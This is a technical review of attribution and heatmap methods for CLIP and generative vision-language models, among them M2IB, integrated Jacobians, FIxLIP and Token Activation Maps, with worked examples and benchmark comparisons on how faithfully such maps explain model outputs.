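M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck) asks how much of the image's features CLIP can lose while its embedding still matches the text. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, add noise to the features *f* of one chosen layer:

$$z=\lambda\odot f+\sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

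Here ε is random noise, σ sets its strength, and λ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. A feature with λ = 1 passes through unchanged, and one with λ = 0 becomes pure noise. For each image-text pair, the method adjusts λ over ten rounds to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(e_{\text{text}},g(z))\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards an embedding *g(z)* that matches the text embedding. The second penalises features for carrying more information about the image *x* than noise would. The features that remain mark the important regions.

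To test M2IB with ViT-B/32, Wang and colleagues multiplied each image by its map and measured how far its similarity to the caption fell. On 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, the average fall was 1.11 for M2IB, 1.63 for GAME and 4.96 for Grad-CAM. This measure alone is easy to do well on, since a map that is white everywhere leaves the image unchanged and causes no fall. The similarity increased for 41.55% of images with M2IB and 37.41% with GAME. M2IB also passed a sanity check, because its maps changed when Wang and colleagues randomised CLIP's weights.

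M2IB did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The gap between its insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet was −0.028, below GAME's 0.025, and its brightest point lay on the object in only 26.40% of images. The two papers use different tests and versions of CLIP, and the method's settings may also matter. The user has to choose the layer, noise strength σ and penalty β, and Wang and colleagues report that different combinations produce different maps. For example, a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area.

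These settings are not properties of CLIP, so one score can have several M2IB maps, and the method does not determine which is right. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the settings with a test that removes the highlighted regions and retrains the model. They also use this test to compare M2IB with other methods, so its results are not independent evidence for settings chosen that way.

### Changing CLIP to get cleaner maps

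Gong and colleagues kept the mapping methods unchanged and fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder so that its embedding of an image stays nearly the same under small pixel changes, even those chosen to disturb it most. The share of images in which the map's brightest point fell on the object rose from 25.77% to 71.15% for a plain map of the score's gradient with respect to each pixel, from 51.00% to 73.98% for Grad-CAM, and from 86.61% to 87.40% for Grad-ECLIP.

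The formulas for the maps stayed the same, so some of the noise in CLIP's gradient maps must come from CLIP itself. If slightly altering scattered pixels changes the score, a scattered gradient map accurately shows that sensitivity. The cleaner maps describe the fine-tuned model, which is less accurate on new tasks. With ViT-L/14, average zero-shot accuracy fell from 72.95% to 70.11% after the mildest fine-tuning and to 60.99% after the strongest.

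## Why one heatmap cannot show which word matched which region

Suppose CLIP scores a photograph of a dog and a ball against the caption "dog and ball". A Grad-ECLIP or GAME map may highlight both objects, but it doesn't show whether CLIP matched "dog" with the dog and "ball" with the ball. With the image embedding *u* and the text embedding *v* scaled to length 1, CLIP's score is a sum of products:

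$$s=\sum_k u_k v_k$$

Every term includes both an image feature and a text feature, so a region's contribution depends on the words. An ordinary map keeps the caption fixed and gives each region a single number, which combines the region's effects through all the words. Researchers call this a first-order attribution. A second-order attribution scores pairs, such as one word and one region.

### Two tables with the same heatmap

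In this invented example, the score is 0.20 and divides exactly among four word-region pairs. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | A: dog region | A: ball region | B: dog region | B: ball region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| "ball" | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Heatmap (column total) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In case A, CLIP matches each word with its own object, and mismatches slightly lower the score. In case B, it relies more on the wrong object for each word, perhaps because dogs and balls often appear together in its training data. Both cases produce the same image heatmap. A heatmap over the words would also be the same, since each word totals 0.10 in both cases. With *m* words and *n* regions, the word and region totals leave (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) entries undetermined. For ten words and 196 patches, that is 1,755 of the 1,960 entries.

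A separate map for the text "dog" avoids the mixing, but it explains a different score from the full caption's. CLIP's text encoder processes the words of a caption together, so "dog" may contribute differently when it stands alone.

### Integrated Jacobians

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, compute a word-by-region table from CLIP's gradients. Let *f* be the score, *a* the image and *b* the text. The method also needs two uninformative references, a black image *r<sub>a</sub>* and a text of padding tokens *r<sub>b</sub>*. It divides up the quantity

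$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

The subtractions remove whatever the text scores with a black image and whatever the image scores with a blank text. What remains equals the integral, along paths from the references to the real inputs, of the second derivative of *f* with respect to one image feature and one text feature. CLIP's two encoders never exchange information, so this double integral splits into two separate ones:

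$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j,\qquad J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th number in the image embedding. The embedding's derivatives with respect to the image features form a Jacobian matrix, which Moeller and colleagues average over 50 steps between the black image and the real one. They do the same for the text. Summing *A<sub>ij</sub>* over the channels of each token gives one number for each patch and text token pair.

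A map for "dog" colours each patch by its entry in that word's row of the table. A map for a phrase uses the sum of its words' rows. Adding each word's entries for the patches inside a box shows which words match that region. Adding all the rows together gives an ordinary heatmap.

The table's entries add up to the whole score only if the three reference terms are near zero. If the score is 0.30, but the text scores 0.15 with a black image, the image scores 0.12 with a blank text, and the two blanks score 0.10 together, the entries add up to 0.13. This could matter for CLIP because it can give unrelated inputs a substantial score, as it did with Cui and Fan's mismatched pairs.

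To save computation, Moeller and colleagues also start from tokens near the end of each encoder rather than from pixels and words. By then, information has mixed across tokens, so an entry may reflect other patches or words.

### Tests with object boxes

Moeller and colleagues tested the tables by selecting the words in a caption that name an object and comparing the resulting map with a box around that object. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on COCO, the brightest patch was inside the box 79.0% of the time, compared with 21.4% when the final patch and word embeddings were multiplied directly. Interaction-CAM, which uses the same formula with a single gradient step and references of zero, achieved 54.6%, so the averaging and the choice of references make a large difference.

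Comparing a map with a box tests its plausibility, but the maps also did well on a test based on the model's score. Deleting patches in the map's order gave an area under the score curve of 16.33, compared with 20.47 for a random order and 21.04 for Interaction-CAM (lower is better).

CLIP models trained on different data gave very different results. The table shows results on COCO for ViT-B/16 models, before and after five rounds of fine-tuning on COCO captions with CLIP's usual loss. The share is the median percentage of positive attribution that fell inside the box.

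| Training data | Brightest patch in box (%) | After fine-tuning | Share in box (%) | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 78.0 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 | 49.4 | 71.1 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 | 43.0 | 57.7 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 | 38.5 | 72.4 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 | 46.5 | 71.4 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 | 44.2 | 57.5 |

Better classifiers do not necessarily have better maps. Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, list an ImageNet accuracy of 68.6% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 73.5% for a DataComp model of the same size. Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP models need direct exposure to some kinds of object before they link the word firmly to the region. The fine-tuning never used the boxes, which supports their conclusion. But the attribution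 method might also work better on some models than others, and the box test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Results varied even more between objects. In the LAION model, the average share inside the box ranged from 92% for sheep to 7% for snowboards. Moeller and colleagues also sorted about 200 of the worst failures from each of three models. Roughly half came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, whose objects usually appear together. This is case B, which an ordinary heatmap would not show.

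### Negative entries and associated words

When an image contained two different named objects, the entry for a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the entry for a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP often penalises mismatches, as in case A. They also swapped an object's name for a plausible wrong one in 100 COCO captions. CLIP's score fell in 95.2% of cases, and the attribution between the name and the object's box fell equally often. On a second dataset, with captions built from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of cases and the attribution in 74.1%.

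Researchers have not settled how far to trust the negative entries. Shankar and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original method's paper, set these entries to zero, saying they are generally considered unreliable.

A word can have a high entry for an object it doesn't name. Shankar and colleagues used 18 scenes from a classic eye-movement experiment, in which people who hear "the boy will eat the" look at a cake before they hear "cake". They added up the table's rows for the words heard so far. In all four CLIP models they tested, the one edible object stood out more from the other objects after "eat" than after a verb like "move", which fits every object.

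### FIxLIP and weighted Banzhaf interactions

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a method that needs only CLIP's scores for partly hidden inputs. FIxLIP treats the explanation as a cooperative game whose players are the image patches and text tokens. For any set *M* of visible patches and tokens, the value of the game, ν(*M*), is CLIP's score with everything else hidden. The method blanks out hidden patches and stops the text encoder from attending to hidden tokens.

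An interaction compares four such scores. The related method *MultiSHAP* (2025) also uses this comparison. Suppose the score is 0.30 with both the word "dog" and a certain patch visible, 0.24 with only the patch, 0.22 with only the word, and 0.23 with neither. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.24 − 0.22 + 0.23 = 0.07, the amount by which the joint effect of the word and patch exceeds the sum of their separate effects. The result may change when other tokens are hidden, so one has to average it over many combinations of hidden tokens.

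FIxLIP does this by fitting a simpler function to the scores:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

The fit minimises the average squared difference between ν and $\hat\nu$ over random masks in which each token is visible with probability *p*. The resulting *e<sub>ij</sub>* are weighted Banzhaf interactions. With *p* = 0.5, every mask counts equally. A higher *p* gives more weight to masks that hide few tokens, and so to inputs more like those CLIP was trained on.

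Unlike the integrated-Jacobian table, this explanation also includes effects of single tokens and interactions between two words or two patches. The value of token *i* in an ordinary heatmap is

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

If the two invented tables contained all the interactions, with no single-token effects and *p* = 0.5, both would give each region a value of 0.05.

In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the caption mentions a doll and two parking meters, and the strongest interaction linked "doll" to a patch of the image containing the printed word "dollar".

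### Comparison with Grad-ECLIP and GAME

Baniecki and colleagues arranged four ImageNet photographs in a grid to make each test image, and paired the images with texts naming one to four of the objects. The recognition score is the share of total interaction strength that has the correct sign, which is positive between a word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative between that word and the other photographs. The table shows the results for ViT-B/32.

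| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (first-order) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

GAME and Grad-ECLIP score low largely because of arithmetic. If a method uses one map without negative values for all four words, the shares of brightness in the four photographs add up to 1, so the average share in the correct photograph is 0.25, wherever the map is bright. With two named objects, such a map can't score above 0.50. First-order Shapley values can do better because they include negative values, which count as correct for every word that names a different photograph. The test therefore shows the limits of a single map, but it provides little evidence about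 whether GAME or Grad-ECLIP correctly measures each region's total effect.

First-order methods can pass if run repeatedly. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compute a map for every subset of the words and average how much adding each word changes each patch's attribution. With ViT-B/16 and four objects, this raised GAME from 0.25 to 0.90 and Grad-ECLIP from 0.25 to 0.84. Integrated Jacobians scored 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.79, and both took much longer to compute.

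FIxLIP's main advantage is that it better predicts CLIP's scores for masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 new masks for each of 1,000 COCO pairs and calculated the rank correlation between CLIP's real scores and those predicted by adding up the explanation's values for the visible tokens. GAME, Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians reached only about 0.5. FIxLIP did better, partly because it fits its values to masks of the same kind. The choice of *p* also matters. An explanation fitted with *p* = 0.7 predicted scores for the heavily masked inputs of *p* = 0.3 much better than the reverse.

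FIxLIP also did better than integrated Jacobians on deletion and insertion, although integrated Jacobians had done best in Moeller and colleagues' own tests. Moeller and colleagues alter only the image or only the text, while Baniecki and colleagues remove patches and words together. In the latter tests, the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or the text also matter, and a table of word-region pairs omits them.

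### Computational cost

The number of pairs grows quickly with input size, reaching 25,425 for an image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens. For larger models, Baniecki and colleagues therefore keep only the 72 most important tokens or only the word-patch pairs. They fit each explanation to about two million scores. To compute these faster, they encode the masked images and masked texts separately, then compare every image with every text. For 49 patches and 20 text tokens, about 3,550 masked images and 590 masked texts are enough. This made the scoring over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster, but it is still much slower than a first-order map, which takes about a second.

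Integrated Jacobians need fewer runs but a lot of memory. Baniecki and colleagues, using GPUs with 40 GB of memory, could not run the published code on ViT-B/16 for texts longer than 24 tokens.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) replaces FIxLIP's regression with decision trees that learn to predict the score from the mask, then calculates the interactions exactly from the trees. With 1,000 to 100,000 masked pairs per explanation, the trees gave better deletion and insertion results than the original regression in about the same time.

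## Activation maps for generated words

A generative vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, but at each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Class activation methods carry over if one chooses a target token and treats its logit as the class score. The logit comes from a single vector, the final-layer state *h* at the position that produces the next token:

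$$z_k=w_k\cdot h$$

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* contains the output weights for token *k*. The simplest map applies the same weights to the final-layer state *h<sub>j</sub>* of each image token *j*, so *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h<sub>j</sub>* is the score for the word at that image token. This is the original class activation map (CAM), and language-model researchers call the same operation a logit lens. Other maps, such as Grad-CAM, use gradients of the target's logit instead.

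### LLaVA-CAM

Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024), in *From Redundancy to Relevance*, took the gradient route with LLaVA-CAM. They adapted Smooth Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM for image classifiers that averages maps over noisy copies of the image. LLaVA-CAM works as follows:

1. It adds up the logits of the answer's tokens to get one score for the whole answer.
2. It computes a Grad-CAM map of this score from the features of a chosen layer at the image positions, with a weight α<sub>c</sub> for each channel *c*.
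3. It repeats this for *N* copies of the image with random noise added, and averages the maps:

$$M_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Big(0,\sum_c\alpha_c^{(n)}x_{jc}^{(n)}\Big)$$

Because the logits are added, the map mixes the evidence for every word in the answer. To map a single word, one can keep only that word's logit. *SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, does this for the tokens that name its classes.

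The user also has to choose where in the network to take the features. Zhang and colleagues take them just after the normalisation step that follows attention, because the maps looked clearest there.

In LLaVA-1.5, the maps concentrated on relevant regions in the early and middle layers and became scattered in later ones.

### How the map for "fork" lights up the plate

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a caption in which Qwen2-VL-2B mentions a plate and then a fork. The CAM for "fork" highlights both objects. The paper calls this interference from context, meaning the prompt and all earlier answer tokens.

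To check how common the problem is, they compared random pairs of maps and found that more closely related words had more similar maps. The correlation between relatedness and the distance between maps was −0.16, or −0.36 when they paired each word with the word most closely related to it. Relatedness therefore explains only about 3% of the variation in distance in the first case and 13% in the second.

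The word "plate" earlier in the caption cannot have changed the raw map for "fork". In these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, and the image comes before the question and the answer, so the states at the image positions are fixed before the model writes its first word.

The raw map does not use the state that produces the word, so the overlap must come from the image states and the output weights. The weights for "fork" and "plate" may point in similar directions, or the image states over a plate may also encode things that usually accompany plates. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the overlap to the state that produces the word. In its example, the map for "rider" spreads onto the horse because that state still carries information about the earlier word "horse".

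### How TAM works

Li and colleagues' method, the Token Activation Map (TAM), subtracts the maps of earlier words and then smooths the result.

**Raw maps.** TAM computes a CAM for every prompt and answer token, with negative values set to zero. For token *k*, the value at image position *j* is

$$A_{k,j}=\max(0,\;w_k\cdot h_j)$$

**Weighted sum of earlier maps.** For a target token *t*, each earlier token *k* gets a relevance *r<sub>k</sub>*, which is the target's logit read from the state at that token's position, with negative values again set to zero. The context map is the average of the earlier maps, weighted by relevance:

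$$E_j=\sum_{k<t}\frac{r_k}{\sum_l r_l}\,A_{k,j}$$

The method sets an earlier token's relevance to zero when that token is identical to the target. Otherwise the second "dog" in a caption would lose the evidence it shares with the first.

**Scale and subtraction.** The scale *s* makes the context map fit the target's map as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. TAM then subtracts the scaled context map:

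$$s=\frac{\sum_j A_{t,j}E_j}{\sum_j E_j^2}\qquad\qquad R_j=A_{t,j}-s\,E_j$$

Suppose an image has three regions, and the raw map for "fork" is 5 on the fork, 5 on the plate and 1 on the table. The context map, mostly from "plate", is 1 on the fork, 7 on the plate and 0 on the table. The scale is 40/50 = 0.8, and the subtraction leaves 4.2 on the fork, −0.6 on the plate and 1 on the table. Setting negative values to zero removes the plate from the map.

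**Rank Gaussian filter.** The maps also contain isolated bright and dark spots. For each position, the filter sorts the nine values in the surrounding 3 by 3 window and combines them, giving the most weight to the median. The value with rank *i*, counting from 0 to 8, has the weight

$$g_i=\exp\left(-\frac{(i-4)^2}{2(\sigma/\mu)^2}\right)$$

where σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the nine values. Suppose a value of 10 is surrounded by eight values of 1. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the filter replaces the 10 with about 1.05, whereas a plain average would give 2. Finally, TAM sets any remaining negative values to zero.

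Leaving aside the clipping of negative values, the subtraction amounts to changing the output weights:

$$R_j=h_j\cdot\Big(w_t-s\sum_{k<t}\frac{r_k}{\sum_l r_l}w_k\Big)$$

This subtraction has the same form as the one in CLIP Surgery, which removes an average text embedding. It makes a TAM map depend on word order even though the image states do not. TAM subtracts the plate's map from the fork's in "a plate and a fork", but does the opposite in "a fork and a plate".

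### Scoring object words and function words

Li and colleagues evaluate plausibility with three measures. *Obj-IoU* covers nouns that name an outlined object. It turns the map into a foreground and a background with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the values into two groups. If *B<sub>i</sub>* is the foreground for word *i* and *G<sub>i</sub>* the object's outline, the score over *o* words is

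$$\text{Obj-IoU}=\frac{1}{o}\sum_{i=1}^{o}\frac{|B_i\cap G_i|}{|B_i\cup G_i|}$$

If a word consists of several tokens, the one with the best overlap counts.

*Func-IoU* covers function words such as "and" and "the", which should have dark maps if they owe nothing to the image. It is the share of the image that stays below the average threshold for the nouns in the same caption. *F1-IoU* combines the two scores so that a method has to do well on both:

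$$\text{F1-IoU}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Obj-IoU}\cdot\text{Func-IoU}}{\text{Obj-IoU}+\text{Func-IoU}}$$

The function words include pronouns such as "he" and "her". A model may well generate "her" because of what it detects in the picture, and a faithful map would then highlight the person and lower the score. Func-IoU therefore assumes that the model doesn't use the image to generate function words, which a faithfulness test would have to establish.

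The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions for 5,000 COCO images.

| Version | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map (CAM) | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| Filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Both (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

On its own, the subtraction mainly darkens the maps of function words, while the filter improves the overlap with objects. Together they add 8.96 points to F1-IoU, more than the sum of their separate gains. The filter's exact design matters little, since replacing it with an ordinary Gaussian blur gives 38.16%.

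TAM also had a higher F1-IoU than CAM in all seven models that Li and colleagues tested, from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5 families. On COCO, the gains ranged from 5.45 to 11.01 points. On GranDf, another dataset with outlined objects, the gain for Qwen2-VL-2B came almost entirely from function words. Obj-IoU rose only from 17.85% to 18.65%, while Func-IoU rose from 62.15% to 88.97%.

### Low scores for attention and relevance propagation

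*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COCO comparison and added LLaVA-CAM. CP-LRP and AttnLRP are versions of relevance propagation for transformers.

| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |
| CP-LRP | 9.90 | 53.97 | 16.73 |
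| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.52 | 62.83 | 29.78 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.78 | 40.14 | 30.64 |
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

Attention maps have only a few bright positions, so they rarely cover an object but are almost blank for function words. The two LRP variants also do poorly on objects, and they highlight much of the image for function words.

These scores don't show that attention or LRP maps are less faithful than TAM's. LRP follows the model's computation, so it might correctly assign importance to a few scattered image tokens. TAM identifies which image states resemble the word. Such a method has an advantage when maps are scored by their overlap with the object the word names.

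### Final states that no later word uses

Let *h<sub>j</sub><sup>L</sup>* be the state at position *j* after the last layer, *L*. At the position that produces the target, the last layer's attention draws on the states that *enter* the layer, *h<sub>j</sub><sup>L−1</sup>*. The layer also updates the image positions, but the only remaining step is to compute logits from each state separately. The updated image states would affect only the predictions made at their own positions, which the system ignores. For every image position *j*,

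$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h_j^{L}}=0$$

Later answer tokens don't use these states either. They use saved keys and values from earlier positions, but the last layer computes its keys and values from its input. Transformer-based CLIP also leaves its final patch tokens unused.

Replacing the final state at every image position with random numbers would therefore leave the model's answer unchanged, but it would make the TAM map meaningless, because TAM is computed from those states. A TAM map shows where the image states encode something that resembles the word, but it can't by itself show which regions the model used to choose that word.

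For these models, CAM and Grad-CAM agree only if Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from the text position that produces the word and applies them to the image positions. Li and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because the gradient of a logit with respect to the final state is the vector of output weights. That is true at the text position, if one ignores the final normalisation, but the gradient is zero at the image positions.

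LLaVA-CAM has the same difficulty in the last of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers. It uses features from after the layer's attention step, when those at image positions can no longer affect the answer. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that many image features contribute in this layer, and they suggest that the model looks back at the image before answering. If the method gets its channel weights by averaging gradients over all positions, including text, the map could be non-zero anyway and would not be evidence of looking back. Zhang and colleagues also found separate evidence, a rise in attention to the image in this layer, but they describe the idea as speculative and unverified.

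Image states may also matter little in some layers before the final one. Zhang and colleagues removed all 576 image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 part-way through the network and looked for the layer after which this no longer hurt the answers. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, that layer was about 12, and accuracy was 66.48%, compared with 65.00% for the unmodified model. The layer was about 18 for questions about text in images and about 30 for captions. By those layers, the text positions presumably contain what the model needs from the image. This fits the three stages that *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis* (2025) describes in a summary of earlier work, in which text tokens first absorb general visual features, then details of particular objects, and the deeper layers combine them into an answer.

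The final image states can still locate objects because they develop from earlier states that the model does use, and because the same weights process image and text positions. A region that encodes "fork" in the last layer probably encoded something similar when the text positions used it in earlier layers. But this is an assumption for each word and image, and it could be wrong when the model predicts the word from a language prior or when the evidence for the word lies outside the object it names.

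Fixed-prefix scoring gives some idea of how often it holds. This test rescores the target token on an altered image but keeps the prompt and earlier answer tokens unchanged, which avoids Li and colleagues' objection that masking changes the generated text. Liang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of an object word fell. For Qwen2-VL-2B, it fell by 0.94 with TAM and 0.87 with CAM. For InternVL2.5-8B, it fell by 1.07 with TAM and 0.12 with CAM.

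On average, TAM's maps therefore mark regions that affect object words. But object words usually depend on the object, so a hand-drawn outline of the object might do equally well. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025), Chen, Guo and colleagues criticize activation maps for lacking a direct causal link between input and output, and they found that TAM performs much worse on LLaVA-1.5 than on newer models.

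In a different check, which they call a placebo test, Li and colleagues replaced the target token's map with that of a random earlier token, and Obj-IoU fell to 6.2%. This shows that the maps differ between words and that the right map fits the object best, but not that the highlighted region caused the word, because the test changes neither the image nor anything inside the model.

### When two words share the same evidence

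In "a black dog", both "black" and "dog" should depend on the pixels of the dog. Suppose the raw map for "dog" correctly highlights the dog, with a value of 6 there and 2 on the background, while the context map, mostly from "black", has values of 5 and 1. The least-squares scale for the context map is 32/26, or about 1.23. Subtracting the scaled context map leaves −0.15 on the dog and 0.77 on the background, so after clipping only the background is bright.

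The cause is the least-squares fit. It makes the remainder *R* uncorrelated with the context map in the sense that

$$\sum_j R_j E_j=0$$

*E* has no negative values, so if *R* is positive in one place where the context map is bright, it must be negative in another. Liang and colleagues describe the same step as a projection and point out that it is biased whenever the target's real evidence overlaps with the context map.

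TAM's weighting increases this risk because it gives the most weight to related words, which are the most likely to share evidence with the target. The exemption for identical tokens does not cover pairs such as "dog" and "puppy". Liang and colleagues reverse the weighting. They compare the 50 most likely next tokens at each earlier position with those at the target position, and give more weight to earlier positions with less overlap. The table compares the options for Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO, all with the rank Gaussian filter.

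| Context maps subtracted | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| All weighted equally | 27.84 | 49.85 | 35.72 |
| More weight to related words (TAM) | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| More weight to unrelated words | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 |

For object words, the three weightings perform almost equally well, with the simple average slightly ahead. The large differences in F1-IoU come from function words. This suggests that the fork and plate are not the typical case, because if related words caused most of the trouble, giving them more weight should help object words most. The subtraction may mainly remove a pattern that appears in the maps of nearly all words, much like the bright spots that CLIP's maps share across labels.

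Liang and colleagues' full method, ERCR, also averages maps from the image at three sizes, which raises F1-IoU to 44.45%. In the maps for object words, their subtraction removed 82.97% of the total activation outside the object's outline but kept only 42.28% of the total inside it. The outlines can't show how much of the activation removed from inside was real evidence for the word.

Fixed-prefix scoring could help answer that. For a phrase like "black dog", one could mask the dog in the image and rescore both words. If both probabilities fall sharply, both words depend on the dog, and a faithful map for "dog" should keep that region bright. The published tests average over all object words, so they could miss a failure that occurs mainly in such phrases.

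### TAM as evidence about models

Li and colleagues use TAM to diagnose errors. In one example, a model labels land birds pasted onto water backgrounds as waterbirds, and TAM highlights the water. They conclude that the background caused the mistake. This may be right, but the maps show only that the image states over the water resemble the word. Replacing the water with a forest and rescoring the word would test the conclusion directly.

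They also suggest that a model with better maps has better alignment between vision and language. Their own COCO results give reason for caution, since InternVL2.5-8B has a lower F1-IoU than the 2B version (30.73% against 32.19%). If a model never uses certain states, it can store less about objects in them without becoming worse at seeing those objects.

Fanelli and colleagues applied TAM to Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 popular paintings. They sorted 12,878 words and phrases by type and measured how evenly each one's map was spread, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The maps averaged 0.953 for depicted objects, 0.965 for descriptions of style and 0.968 for descriptions of mood. The brightest tenth of the map held 30.3% of the total activation for objects and 26.4% for style.

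The order is as expected, and it held in a comparison of phrases of equal length. But the differences are small, and position in the text could contribute to them. The model was prompted for the content and style of the painting, so style words probably tend to come later, when TAM has more context to subtract. Comparing words at similar positions would show how much position matters.

In the same study, Fanelli and colleagues tested whether TAM can be used to distinguish recognition from guessing. The model named the right artist about 82% of the time but the right title only 28%. For each artist and title the model named, they calculated "visual reliance", the share of TAM's evidence that comes from the image instead of the earlier text. Visual reliance averaged 0.93 for correct artists and 0.85 for wrong ones, but did not clearly differ between correct and wrong titles. They take this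 as a hint that the model recognises artists from the painting and invents titles from its language prior.

The measure cannot support that reading. The argument about unused final states also applies to earlier text positions, except the one that directly produces the word. Visual reliance therefore mostly compares two sets of states that the model did not use for that word. The difference also disappeared when Fanelli and colleagues measured it relative to the rest of each painting's description. Asking the model for the artist with the painting hidden would test more directly whether the name comes from the image.

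*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares TAM maps with attention maps to explain why models contradict themselves about pairs of nearly identical images, for example by calling the same pair both "same" and "different". It distinguishes two failures. In "perceptual blindness", the model barely attends to the region that differs. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", the model attends to the right region but describes it wrongly.

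A mismatch between the two maps is weak evidence of either failure, because the maps measure different things and can differ even when the model answers correctly. The diagnosis would be stronger if Lv and colleagues had shown that the mismatch is rarer for correct answers, or that restoring attention to the neglected region corrects wrong answers.

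## Attention maps in generative models and the tokens that absorb attention

TAM and similar methods compute their maps from final image states that the model never uses. Attention maps avoid this problem because they show the weights the model applies when it moves information from the image to the text. However, a few image tokens, called attention sinks, often receive much of the attention regardless of the question, and removing them may barely change the answer.

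### Reading a map from layers and heads

In layer ℓ and head *h*, the token at position *i* draws on token *j* with the weight

$$\alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the query at position *i*, *k<sub>j</sub>* is the key of token *j*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is their length. To map a target token, one takes the weights at the position that produces it, keeps those on the image tokens, and averages them over the heads and over one or more layers. That position is the one just *before* the target, since the weights at the target's own position help to produce the next token. Some researchers instead average over all the words of the question.

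The choice of layer can determine what an attention map shows. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. The most-attended image token lay inside the box around the relevant object in 80% of images at the best of the model's 36 layers, but in none at layer 30.

Rescaling a map also hides how much total attention the image receives, so a head with 2% of its attention on the image can produce as vivid a map as one with 80%. In the same model, 57% of the attention from the question goes to the first text token, averaged over the layers measured.

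### Why a large weight can have little effect

As in CLIP, the attention step multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results, so a token's contribution depends on both the weight and the vector. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.05, while a patch on the dog has a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 2. The sky patch contributes a vector of length 0.03 and the dog patch contributes one of length 0.04, yet the sky patch is 30 times as bright on the attention map.

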